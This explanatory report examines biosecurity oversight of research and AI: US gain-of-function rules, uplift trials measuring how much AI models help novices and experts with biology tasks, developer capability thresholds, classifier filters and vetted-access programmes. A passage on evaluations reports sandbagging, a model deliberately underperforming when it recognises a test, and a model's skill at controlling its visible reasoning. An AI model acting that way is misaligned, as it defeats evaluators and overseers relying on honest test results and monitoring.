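The highest-stakes reviews were very rare. GAO found that from 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred four projects to the health department's panel. The scientists changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. For two of the four, the panel recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but concluded that no safer method could answer the same question.

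The lower tier involved more projects. Between late 2017 and mid-2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that used agents covered by the dual-use policies. Because grants last several years, some projects were counted in more than one year. The agencies told the White House, but not the public, how many of these projects counted as dual-use research of concern and what precautions applied. GAO recommended that the department publish such information, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

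Four referrals in more than seven years could mean that hardly anyone proposes such experiments, or that scientists and NIH staff missed some. The prospect of review may also have led applicants to change their proposals before they reached the panel. One NIH institute lets applicants go to the panel, alter or drop the work, or submit a new proposal, and an applicant worried about their career may well drop the work. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because nobody reports how many proposals changed at that stage.

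Evidence on compliance is also thin. GAO found the agencies' procedures generally consistent with national biosafety guidance, but that doesn't show whether scientists classified their own experiments correctly, which a system of self-assessment depends on. The audits in the 2026 policy could provide the first good measure of this, if the central body uses them and publishes the results.

Panels also had to weigh benefits on which experts disagree. GAO interviewed eight specialists. Seven said risky gain-of-function work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, and seven said it can pose safety and security risks. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses. The sample is small and GAO did not choose it to be representative, but a reviewer whose advisers were this divided would get little help in assessing the benefits.

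The rules burden everyone, including laboratories that do nothing dangerous. The 2024 policy, as quoted by COGR, instructed institutions to "develop the necessary infrastructure and personnel". The 2026 policy also requires them to appoint a contact person, certify every application, train researchers each year and keep records. GAO did not examine what these requirements cost.

The 2025 suspension had more visible effects than the years of review before it. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), it stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis and some on antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden catastrophe the rules are meant to prevent.

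### Lists against open-ended tests

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the 2026 change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of research. That is broadly right, though the list of outcomes remains and the main change is that any organism can now qualify.

A list of agents is easy to apply. A doctoral student can check it in a minute, two universities will reach the same answer, and a scientist whose organism is not on it can proceed. But somebody must already know an organism is dangerous before adding it. The coronaviruses and the mousepox virus were not listed in 2012. A list also draws attention to which organism is used, when the danger may lie in what the experiment does to it.

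An open-ended test can cover a hazard that nobody has listed, but it also creates uncertainty. The 2026 policy uses the word "substantial" to separate banned research from research that can proceed after review, but does not define it. It does define having "the potential" for an outcome, using the 2024 wording about a non-trivial likelihood. If experts put the chance of a dangerous result at one in twenty, that is probably not trivial, but the policy does not make clear whether it is substantial. The project's legal eligibility for funding depends on that distinction.

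Critics have called the American rules both too weak and too subjective. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported the long-standing complaint that the policies of 2014, 2017 and 2024 did not really restrict the most dangerous experiments. The small number of referrals, four, fits that complaint. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the new policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the office that coordinated the health department's reviews, faults the earlier policies as complex and subjective. That criticism is hard to accept from the government, which has just replaced a list with a test of "significant negative societal consequences".

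Other critics think the new policy will stop useful science. The American Society for Microbiology warned that broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. Huxiu reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

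The government replies that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against biological weapons. The policy also allows a review within 30 days in declared emergencies or where national security requires it. This answers the objection for a company that is already making a vaccine, but it does much less for basic research that might one day suggest a vaccine, because the scientist cannot yet name the product. An article in The Dispatch that defended the 2024 policy similarly noted that not even experts know in advance which lines of research will be most promising.

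SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of regulation fear the rules' vague wording will complicate matters. Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Both are possible because universities may interpret the same text differently, with cautious ones flagging far more research than confident ones.

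Combining a list with a functional definition would work better than using either alone. The 2024 policy came close, listing familiar agents and using a functional definition for anything that could cause a pandemic, but it had no quick way to get an answer in doubtful cases. If the new central body published short, anonymised decisions, scientists could learn what counts as "substantial", and the open-ended test would slowly become more predictable.

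### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea to borrow is repeated review. The AI Act's tiers depend largely on a purpose fixed before release, whereas under the American rules scientists must reconsider an experiment's classification when the work changes. Repeated review suits open-ended research with a general-purpose model.

The timing of review would have to change, because Anthropic's agents finished their enzyme search in 21 hours, before a 24-hour notice would have been due. An annual check would be far too slow. A better time for review is when people first see the agents' findings, which in that search were in the 19 reports the agents filed for human readers. The laboratory could also instruct the agent to pause and ask for a person if its work points towards one of the seven outcomes. This instruction would have the same weakness as the investigator's self-assessment, so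 somebody should regularly read a sample of the results the agent did not flag.

The list of outcomes works fairly well for AI models, because a reviewer can ask about spread or resistance to treatment whether a person or a model proposed the experiment. The list of agents works poorly, because a laboratory works with a few identifiable organisms, while a general-purpose model can discuss all of them.

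Funding conditions are a less effective way to control AI than biology. An American university can hardly refuse conditions on federal grants, and the 2026 policy takes advantage of this by requiring any institution with federal life-science money to evaluate all its life-science research and report risky work that others pay for. Privately funded companies don't depend on federal grants. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow it, and the government would need new legislation to go further. The rules for ordering synthetic DNA have the same gap. By 13 July 2027, NIH grantees must buy from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend screening to other buyers. Funders could still do a good deal to oversee scientists who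 use AI. A grant could require a named person to review what an agent finds, just as grants already require biosafety committees.

Physical containment does not carry over to AI. A laboratory can lock up or destroy a virus, but nobody can do that to downloaded weights or a hazardous design that somebody has read.

The 2026 policy mostly does not address this problem. It prohibits purely computational research, including the use of AI to design new biological agents, only if a foreign entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that resulted from such work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

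There are good reasons to wait until the laboratory stage to review a design. Most designs fail, reviewing every one would be impractical, and a design harms nobody until somebody makes it. But the case for waiting depends on whoever makes the design being subject to review. A scientist could publish an unreviewed design, and someone without a federal grant could make it. Waiting is also hard to reconcile with the policy's own definition of serious consequences, which includes information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread.

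### The worrying enzyme goes to review

The microbiology group's worrying result is an enzyme on the agent's ranked list. The American rules do not bind a European university that receives no American funding, but they are a useful test of the result.

The enzyme would almost certainly have fallen outside both categories of the 2024 policy, because it is neither a listed agent or toxin nor a pathogen with pandemic potential. The computer search that found it came under the voluntary guidance. The policy encouraged scientists to watch for risky work outside the lists, so whether to raise a concern would have been left to the group's conscience.

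The 2026 policy is broader because its definition of a biological agent includes any component of a microorganism that can harm a human, an animal, a plant or another living organism. Read literally, that includes every bacterial enzyme that kills other bacteria, which is the kind of enzyme the project set out to find. The remaining questions are whether making or altering this enzyme could lead to one of the seven outcomes, and whether the consequences could be serious. The policy does not cover the search itself because it was purely computational. If the partner institute in Denver has federal life-science funding and plans to make the enzyme, its scientists must do the assessment before they apply for money for that work, or stop and do it if they have already begun.

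In Europe the group should set up its own review along the same lines. Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, asks applicants to declare work that others could misuse, but the group would not have had this result when applying. The group leader would normally make the first assessment, but here the member who raised the concern should write it, because the leader has a paper and a commercial partnership at stake. The university's biosafety committee could then appoint about five reviewers with no connection to the group or the drug company. At least one should understand the model well enough to judge how easily someone could use it to find the enzyme again.

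The reviewers should first ask the 2024 question of whether experts would expect harm with more than a trivial likelihood. They also need to know the result's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what is already public. If they see no real danger, they should record why and let the work go on. Otherwise they should write a mitigation plan that pauses laboratory work on this enzyme, limits who can see its entry, delays the upload of the fine-tuned weights, and bars the agent from looking for variants.

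The agent's result may be wrong, and a laboratory test would show it. But the test involves making the enzyme, and a positive result would turn a guess into knowledge that somebody could misuse. The review should therefore come before the test, and the reviewers should agree in advance how the group will stop if the result is bad.

They should review the case again when test results arrive, when the group adopts a more capable model, when anyone drafts a paper, and at least once a year. Their most urgent question is about the drug company, because the list it received may include the enzyme.

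## Measuring whether scientific help is also dangerous help

The reviewers of the worrying enzyme have to judge how much it adds to what people could already find out. Regulators have a similar problem with whole models. To place a model in a tier before anyone knows its uses, they need a way to measure what it would help a malicious person do. Training compute does not measure this, so the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to test systemic-risk models.

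In 2022, scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a model they normally used to look for medicines had proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic, including some known chemical weapons, in under six hours. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the result showed that a model could produce dangerous ideas, but not how much closer those ideas would bring anyone to a weapon.

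### Methods and formulas

Researchers use four main methods.

| Method | What researchers compare | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model's score with experts' scores | Whether the model knows more than specialists | Whether anybody can use the knowledge |
| Trial at a computer | People with and without the model | Whether the model improves answers and plans | Whether the plans work |
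| Laboratory trial | People with and without the model, doing experiments | Whether people get further in practice | Finding materials and setting up a laboratory |
| Expert red teaming | Often nothing; specialists try to get dangerous help from the model | Whether the model could help a skilled person | A measured effect |

Suppose 17% of people succeed at a task with the model and 5% succeed with only their other tools. The uplift is 17 ÷ 5, or 3.4. Researchers may instead report the difference, 12 percentage points, or the odds ratio, about 3.9, which is the odds of success with the model (17 to 83) divided by the odds without it (5 to 95). When a model helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of success rates.

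*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose models behind chatbots, raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The effect is large either way, but a regulator comparing two studies should check that both use the same formula.

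The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Most trials compare people using the model with people using only the internet, but developers also compare a new model with their previous one, which can make the effect look small. If four releases in a row each multiplied the success rate by 1.3, the rate would nearly triple overall.

### Knowledge tests against experts

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 practical questions, written and reviewed by virologists, about laboratory methods and why experiments went wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Later models have widened the lead. *Section 2*, an online summary of safety tests published by Anthropic in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the test, compared with 22.1% for the experts.

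*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack. Scores are also not always comparable, because the Beam developers used only the questions without images, which excluded 172 of the 279 questions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported a similar pattern in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. They are also up to 90% better than experts at helping to fix failed laboratory experiments.

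Those percentages depend on how good the experts were. AISI set the baselines at 48% for chemistry and 38% for biology, using people with a doctorate or equivalent experience, which could mean four years in biosecurity policy. If the 60% is a relative figure, a model that beat the biology baseline by that much would still get nearly four questions in ten wrong. The baselines are also of little use for comparing a model with a narrow specialist, who may know far more about one virus than a biologist chosen for general experience.

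### Novices at a computer

A novice with a good chatbot can now outscore many specialists on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while those with LLMs scored 27.7%, above the 22.1% experts scored in separate testing. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with only the internet and 41.3% with LLMs. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models to their full potential.

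AISI had people write laboratory plans and then checked in a laboratory whether the plans were feasible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This is stronger evidence than a quiz score, although writing a workable plan is easier than following it.

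Trials of this kind can be large because participants need only a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that invited over 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable teams of non-experts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers compared access to an unreleased model with access to the internet. But they divided the teams among four domains and three groups, so each combination had about 44 teams on average.

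### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on practical laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organisation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies were rare and either very short or limited to about ten people.

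The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Both groups used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

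Hong and colleagues' main outcome, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit from AI on this measure.

The AI group did better in other ways. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group reached the step. Across all participants, the gap was not statistically significant in the cell task or any other single task. The cell task gap was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes, so that result could be luck.

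### What nine successes can tell

Only nine people completed the main sequence, which makes this trial a good example of how uncertain uplift can be. The calculation is short:

- With AI: 4 ÷ 77 = 5.2%
- Without AI: 5 ÷ 76 = 6.6%
- Uplift: 5.2 ÷ 6.6 = 0.79

The point estimate is that AI made people about 21% less likely to finish, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

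If two more people in the AI group had finished, the uplift would have been 1.18, and the headline might have been that AI made novices 18% more likely to succeed.

The trial was small because its designers expected more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

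To get more information from the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the main sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32, compared with 0.79 from the raw count, because the model also uses evidence from the other tasks. The pooled estimate is probably the better guide to what AI did that summer, but it depends more on the researchers' assumptions.

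Developers' trials can be just as fragile. In Anthropic's virology trial, summarised in *Section 2*, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their plans, and those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. But people using Opus 4.5, an even older model, made 5.6. Either Opus 4.6 was worse at virology than Opus 4.5, or differences of about one error can arise from who happened to take part.

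Even a precise uplift figure would not directly give the added risk of an attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would imply, and they associated it with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This is only a judgement, but it is reasonable that the risk would rise less than the uplift, because an attacker also needs materials, money and a motive.

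### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

By mid-2025, models did better than most virologists on question-answering tests, yet in a trial, novices who used them were no more likely to finish the laboratory sequence. A regulator who relies on the tests would therefore put the models in a high tier, while one who relies on the trial might not.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants' behaviour fits this. Those who used the models more did no better, and 40% never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

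Tests also tend to use tidier data than scientists encounter in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, points out that existing tests use charts and images chosen for publication, while everyday work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations.

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people get only by doing experiments. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that this accounts for only part of the result. They reread the AI group's notebooks and conversations for the DNA task. One step of that task, choosing the right pieces from a list, needs no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as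 having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, compared with 21% among the 56.

The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift, which is plausible because the tested models are now more than a year old. But corrected advice would help only some of the people who failed. In the original trial, 14 of the 76 people without AI completed the same task, slightly more than in the AI group.

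In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI managed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected them to find hard. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a malicious beginner would have to find.

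A model can also do better in the laboratory than in a test. *ABC-Bench* (2026) asked a model to write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. All three real runs worked, a higher success rate than in a computer simulation. In the real runs, people showed the model each error message until the instructions ran, while in the simulation the model did not always check its own work. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that feedback matters and that a test that allows only one attempt can underestimate a model that people would use over several days.

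### Experts and red teams in 2026

Trials with novices provide little evidence about how much a model would help people who already have training. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer, needs less help and could do more harm with the help they get. Evaluators usually study this group's use of a model through expert red teaming. They often remove the model's safeguards first, because people have sometimes found ways past them.

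SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, but that they still had to supply judgement and perspective. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new biological threats using minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats, according to the system card, OpenAI's published report on its tests (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

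The verdict is useful because it concerns new dangers, which no list of known pathogens would cover. But it is the opinion of two people, and outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI withheld the details for fear of drawing attention to harmful ideas. OpenAI also commissioned a simulation in which the model planned and ran several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. Even an accurate measurement from that test cannot place a model in a tier, because OpenAI, as it acknowledges in the card, has no indicative threshold yet for how much uplift would be concerning.

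Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, applies two thresholds. The first is whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second is whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model meets the first threshold but not the second. The April trials of Mythos Preview had suggested the same. No participant in the virology trial produced a complete plan, and reviewers in a second trial found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

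Separating known weapons from new ones makes sense for a tier because the two need different evidence. Trials with novices provide evidence about help with known weapons. Assessing help with new weapons depends on experts, who are scarce and whose performance is hard to compare, and on originality, which is hard to score.

All these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognised a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of this when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. However, it also reported that the model is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

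Some developers publish only partial details of specialised biological models, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a newer kind of test, without human participants, of whether general-purpose agents can recreate such models from limited public information. This matters for the EU's tiers because a model trained only on protein sequences probably falls outside the rules for general-purpose models. If an agent can rebuild one, it brings back the misuse risk through a model that the rules do cover, and the agent's provider ought to test for it.

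### Benefits from the same models

Each task in the Active Site trial is also part of an ordinary biology education. More participants kept their cells alive with AI, a result that counts as a danger in a biosecurity report but would be a success in a teaching laboratory. A tier based on danger alone would leave out this educational benefit.

Evidence that AI models help scientists is growing. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a standard method of joining DNA 79 times as efficient. Anthropic says its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the model whose agents found ART. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices. Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards,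 so both have the ability that helps a drug designer.

These gains are real, but they are hard to weigh against the risks. The tenfold figure comes from Anthropic's staff using the company's own model on parts of the work, and speeding up one stage of drug design shortens the whole process much less. Researchers have tested the danger in controlled trials, but much of the evidence of benefit consists of successes that companies chose to publish. A regulator comparing the two could err in either direction. Published successes exaggerate the typical benefit, while the largest trial in a physical laboratory may understate the danger because it tested beginners with models that are now more than a year old.

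Independent tests of usefulness have produced more modest results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what experiment to run next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. Gamow Labs, a company that works on this problem, produced the test, and each agent attempted each task once.

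An attacker without expertise would most need help choosing the next experiment, which AI agents do poorly. For now, this weakness limits both scientific use and misuse, and an improvement that makes agents more useful to scientists will probably also remove some of the protection against attackers.

### A small test for the group's model

The microbiology group's reviewers want to know whether the fine-tuned weights would make it easier for a stranger to find the worrying enzyme again. They could test this in a small trial with a harmless enzyme from the same family. Six biologists with no connection to the project would look for the harmless enzyme with the fine-tuned model, and six others would look for it with the original open-weight model and public databases. The comparison group would get the original model because anybody can already download it.

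Suppose three of the first six succeed and one of the second six. This threefold uplift would be weak evidence that the fine-tuning helped, because if it made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least that favourable to the new model about 27% of the time. Reviewers could learn much only from a very lopsided result, such as six successes against none. An even score would not show that the weights are safe to publish, because a test with twelve people could easily miss a real doubling of the success rate.

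The trial is still worth running if it is cheap, mainly because the reviewers can watch how people use the model and where they get stuck. When deciding whether to release the weights, they should rely more on the judgment of a biosecurity specialist who has tried the model for a few days. They should also write down before the trial what result would make them withhold the weights.

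## How developers decide which scientists get full access

A biologist who asks a leading AI model about a toxin is more likely to be restricted by the developer's rules than by the law. The AI Act does not list this use as high-risk, but the developer may refuse to answer the question or pass it to a weaker model unless the biologist's institution has passed a check. Companies usually call this kind of vetted access "trusted access". It relies on the same uplift tests that a regulator might use, but the companies set the thresholds themselves and can change them without legislation.

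### Thresholds that ignore purpose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits the company to precautions when a model reaches one. The table gives each framework's levels for biological and chemical capabilities. The OpenAI and Google rows follow the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

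| Developer | Lower level | Higher level | What the lower level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon | CB-2: it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one | Filters for the public, and fuller access for vetted users |
| OpenAI | High: much the same as CB-1 | Critical: it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | Safeguards before release |
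| Google | It could help people with low or medium resources enough to add severe harm | None | An internally reviewed safety case before general release |

OpenAI's Critical level also requires safeguards during development. The company first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

These levels all depend on how much a model could help the worst person likely to use it, whereas the Act's high-risk tier depends on intended purpose. A developer therefore cannot keep a chatbot below a threshold by describing it as an office tool.

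Capability thresholds are hard to apply in borderline cases. Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed. But he described such decisions as "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects many test results without stating which result would have put the model over the threshold. In one exercise no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and readers cannot tell whether a 5 would have been enough. The threshold can also change. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an "updated threshold" for novel biological and chemical weapons among the year's changes to company policy.

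A threshold classifies a model, but developers still have to decide how to handle each question. Their usage policies, which bind all customers, forbid work on weapons. These policies depend on what the user is trying to do, much as the law does. The filters that enforce the policies cannot detect intent, so they sort questions mostly by subject.

### How research biology came to be blocked

Anthropic first turned on these filters in May 2025 to block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". By June 2026 they covered a much wider range of information. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests had suggested that the model could give an attacker significant uplift, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for every user by weeks or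 months.

The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI model that checks requests and answers for restricted topics. Anthropic writes rules that separate allowed from restricted content and uses them to produce training examples for the classifier. When the classifier detects restricted content, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic also sets a safety margin, so the classifier flags some questions that are very probably harmless.

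The restricted topics include virology, toxicology and molecular design, which cover a large part of medicine. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers began by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Their early questions would have looked much like those of someone trying to make a poison. Some of the model's best work is also in restricted areas. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the protein binders that Mythos 5.1 designed worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. A binder is a molecule that attaches to a chosen target, often the first step towards a drug. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, and a binder for it might become a treatment. The public version of the same model passes such work to a weaker model.

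The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes complaints of excessive blocking. In August 2026, after these complaints, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Students, doctors and patients reading their laboratory results benefited. Professional biologists gained little because research biology stayed restricted. Anthropic also kept strong biology safeguards on the public version of its November model.

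The published numbers don't show how often the filters interrupt scientists' work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected safeguards to trigger in an average of fewer than 5% of sessions, but most sessions had nothing to do with biology. A toxicologist might have had nearly every session interrupted. The 85% figure measures a change, not a rate of false alarms. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but gives no figure. Neither company appears to have published a false-alarm rate for working biologists or chemists, which would be the most useful number for judging these schemes.

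False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose 100,000 people ask biology questions and ten of them mean harm. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops 1% of the others will stop about 1,000 innocent people, more than 100 for each attacker it catches. Attackers should be rarer still among users the developer has checked, so the developer can apply a much looser filter to those users without taking on more risk.

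Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the November model, gives some idea of what vetted scientists gain. On a test of research across many scientific fields, the version for vetted users scored 75.3% and the public version 74.6%. Safeguards therefore make almost no difference to most scientists and mainly affect the few who work near restricted topics. More surprisingly, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on protein design, while the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards, scored 82.6%. For that task, removing the safeguards from a lesser model would help nearly as much as access to the best one.

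### From application to suspension

In 2025 Anthropic vetted the first exempt users by hand, checking whether they were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. Both companies now have application forms.

OpenAI has several access routes. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets organisations use OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer restrictions. GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, requires a separate application. It has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The special access programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for vetted partners working on defences against biological threats.

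Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. In September 2026 only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government. By November it was inviting applications from organisations doing beneficial biomedical research, without mentioning nationality.

OpenAI's application covers the person, the institution and the project. The person must prove their identity and affiliation, and must have authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The organisation confirms that it has a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff (such as regular access reviews) and a named lead who oversees the programme. The project must be biology research that fits the institution's mission. The company can ask for more documents at any time. Much of the application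 relies on the applicant's own word, so the check is probably better at excluding impostors than badly run laboratories.

OpenAI approves a broad range of uses, from vaccine development and genomics to supervised teaching, but a customer may use the access only for activities in its own approved application. The project's purpose therefore matters at this stage, although it plays no part in the thresholds. This purpose differs from the Act's "intended purpose" because the scientist declares it and the company can refuse it. Anthropic loosens its biology filter for vetted users but keeps its other safeguards in place, so approval for biology should not give access to hacking tools.

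Anthropic stores prompts and outputs from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. It is introducing a system that runs automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that is ready, some security customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains nothing, but the company does not offer this to life scientists. OpenAI's terms require customers to report suspected misuse, unauthorised access or a breach of the terms within 24 hours.

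OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. Making a false statement on the form, or failing to report that the information has changed, is a serious breach of contract. The customer must also cover claims against OpenAI arising from use that violates the terms, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. The biology terms include no appeal procedure, and OpenAI can change them by posting a new version.

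Neither company seems to publish how many organisations it has admitted or refused. Anthropic refers to its first participants and to "a set of vetted organizations". The American pathogen reviews were secretive too, but the public at least learned how many projects reached the top panel.

### Leaving out the data

Makers of some specialised biological models instead removed hazardous data before training. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 (2025) without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The company EvolutionaryScale left viral sequences and listed toxins out of the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological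 data that developers use for training.

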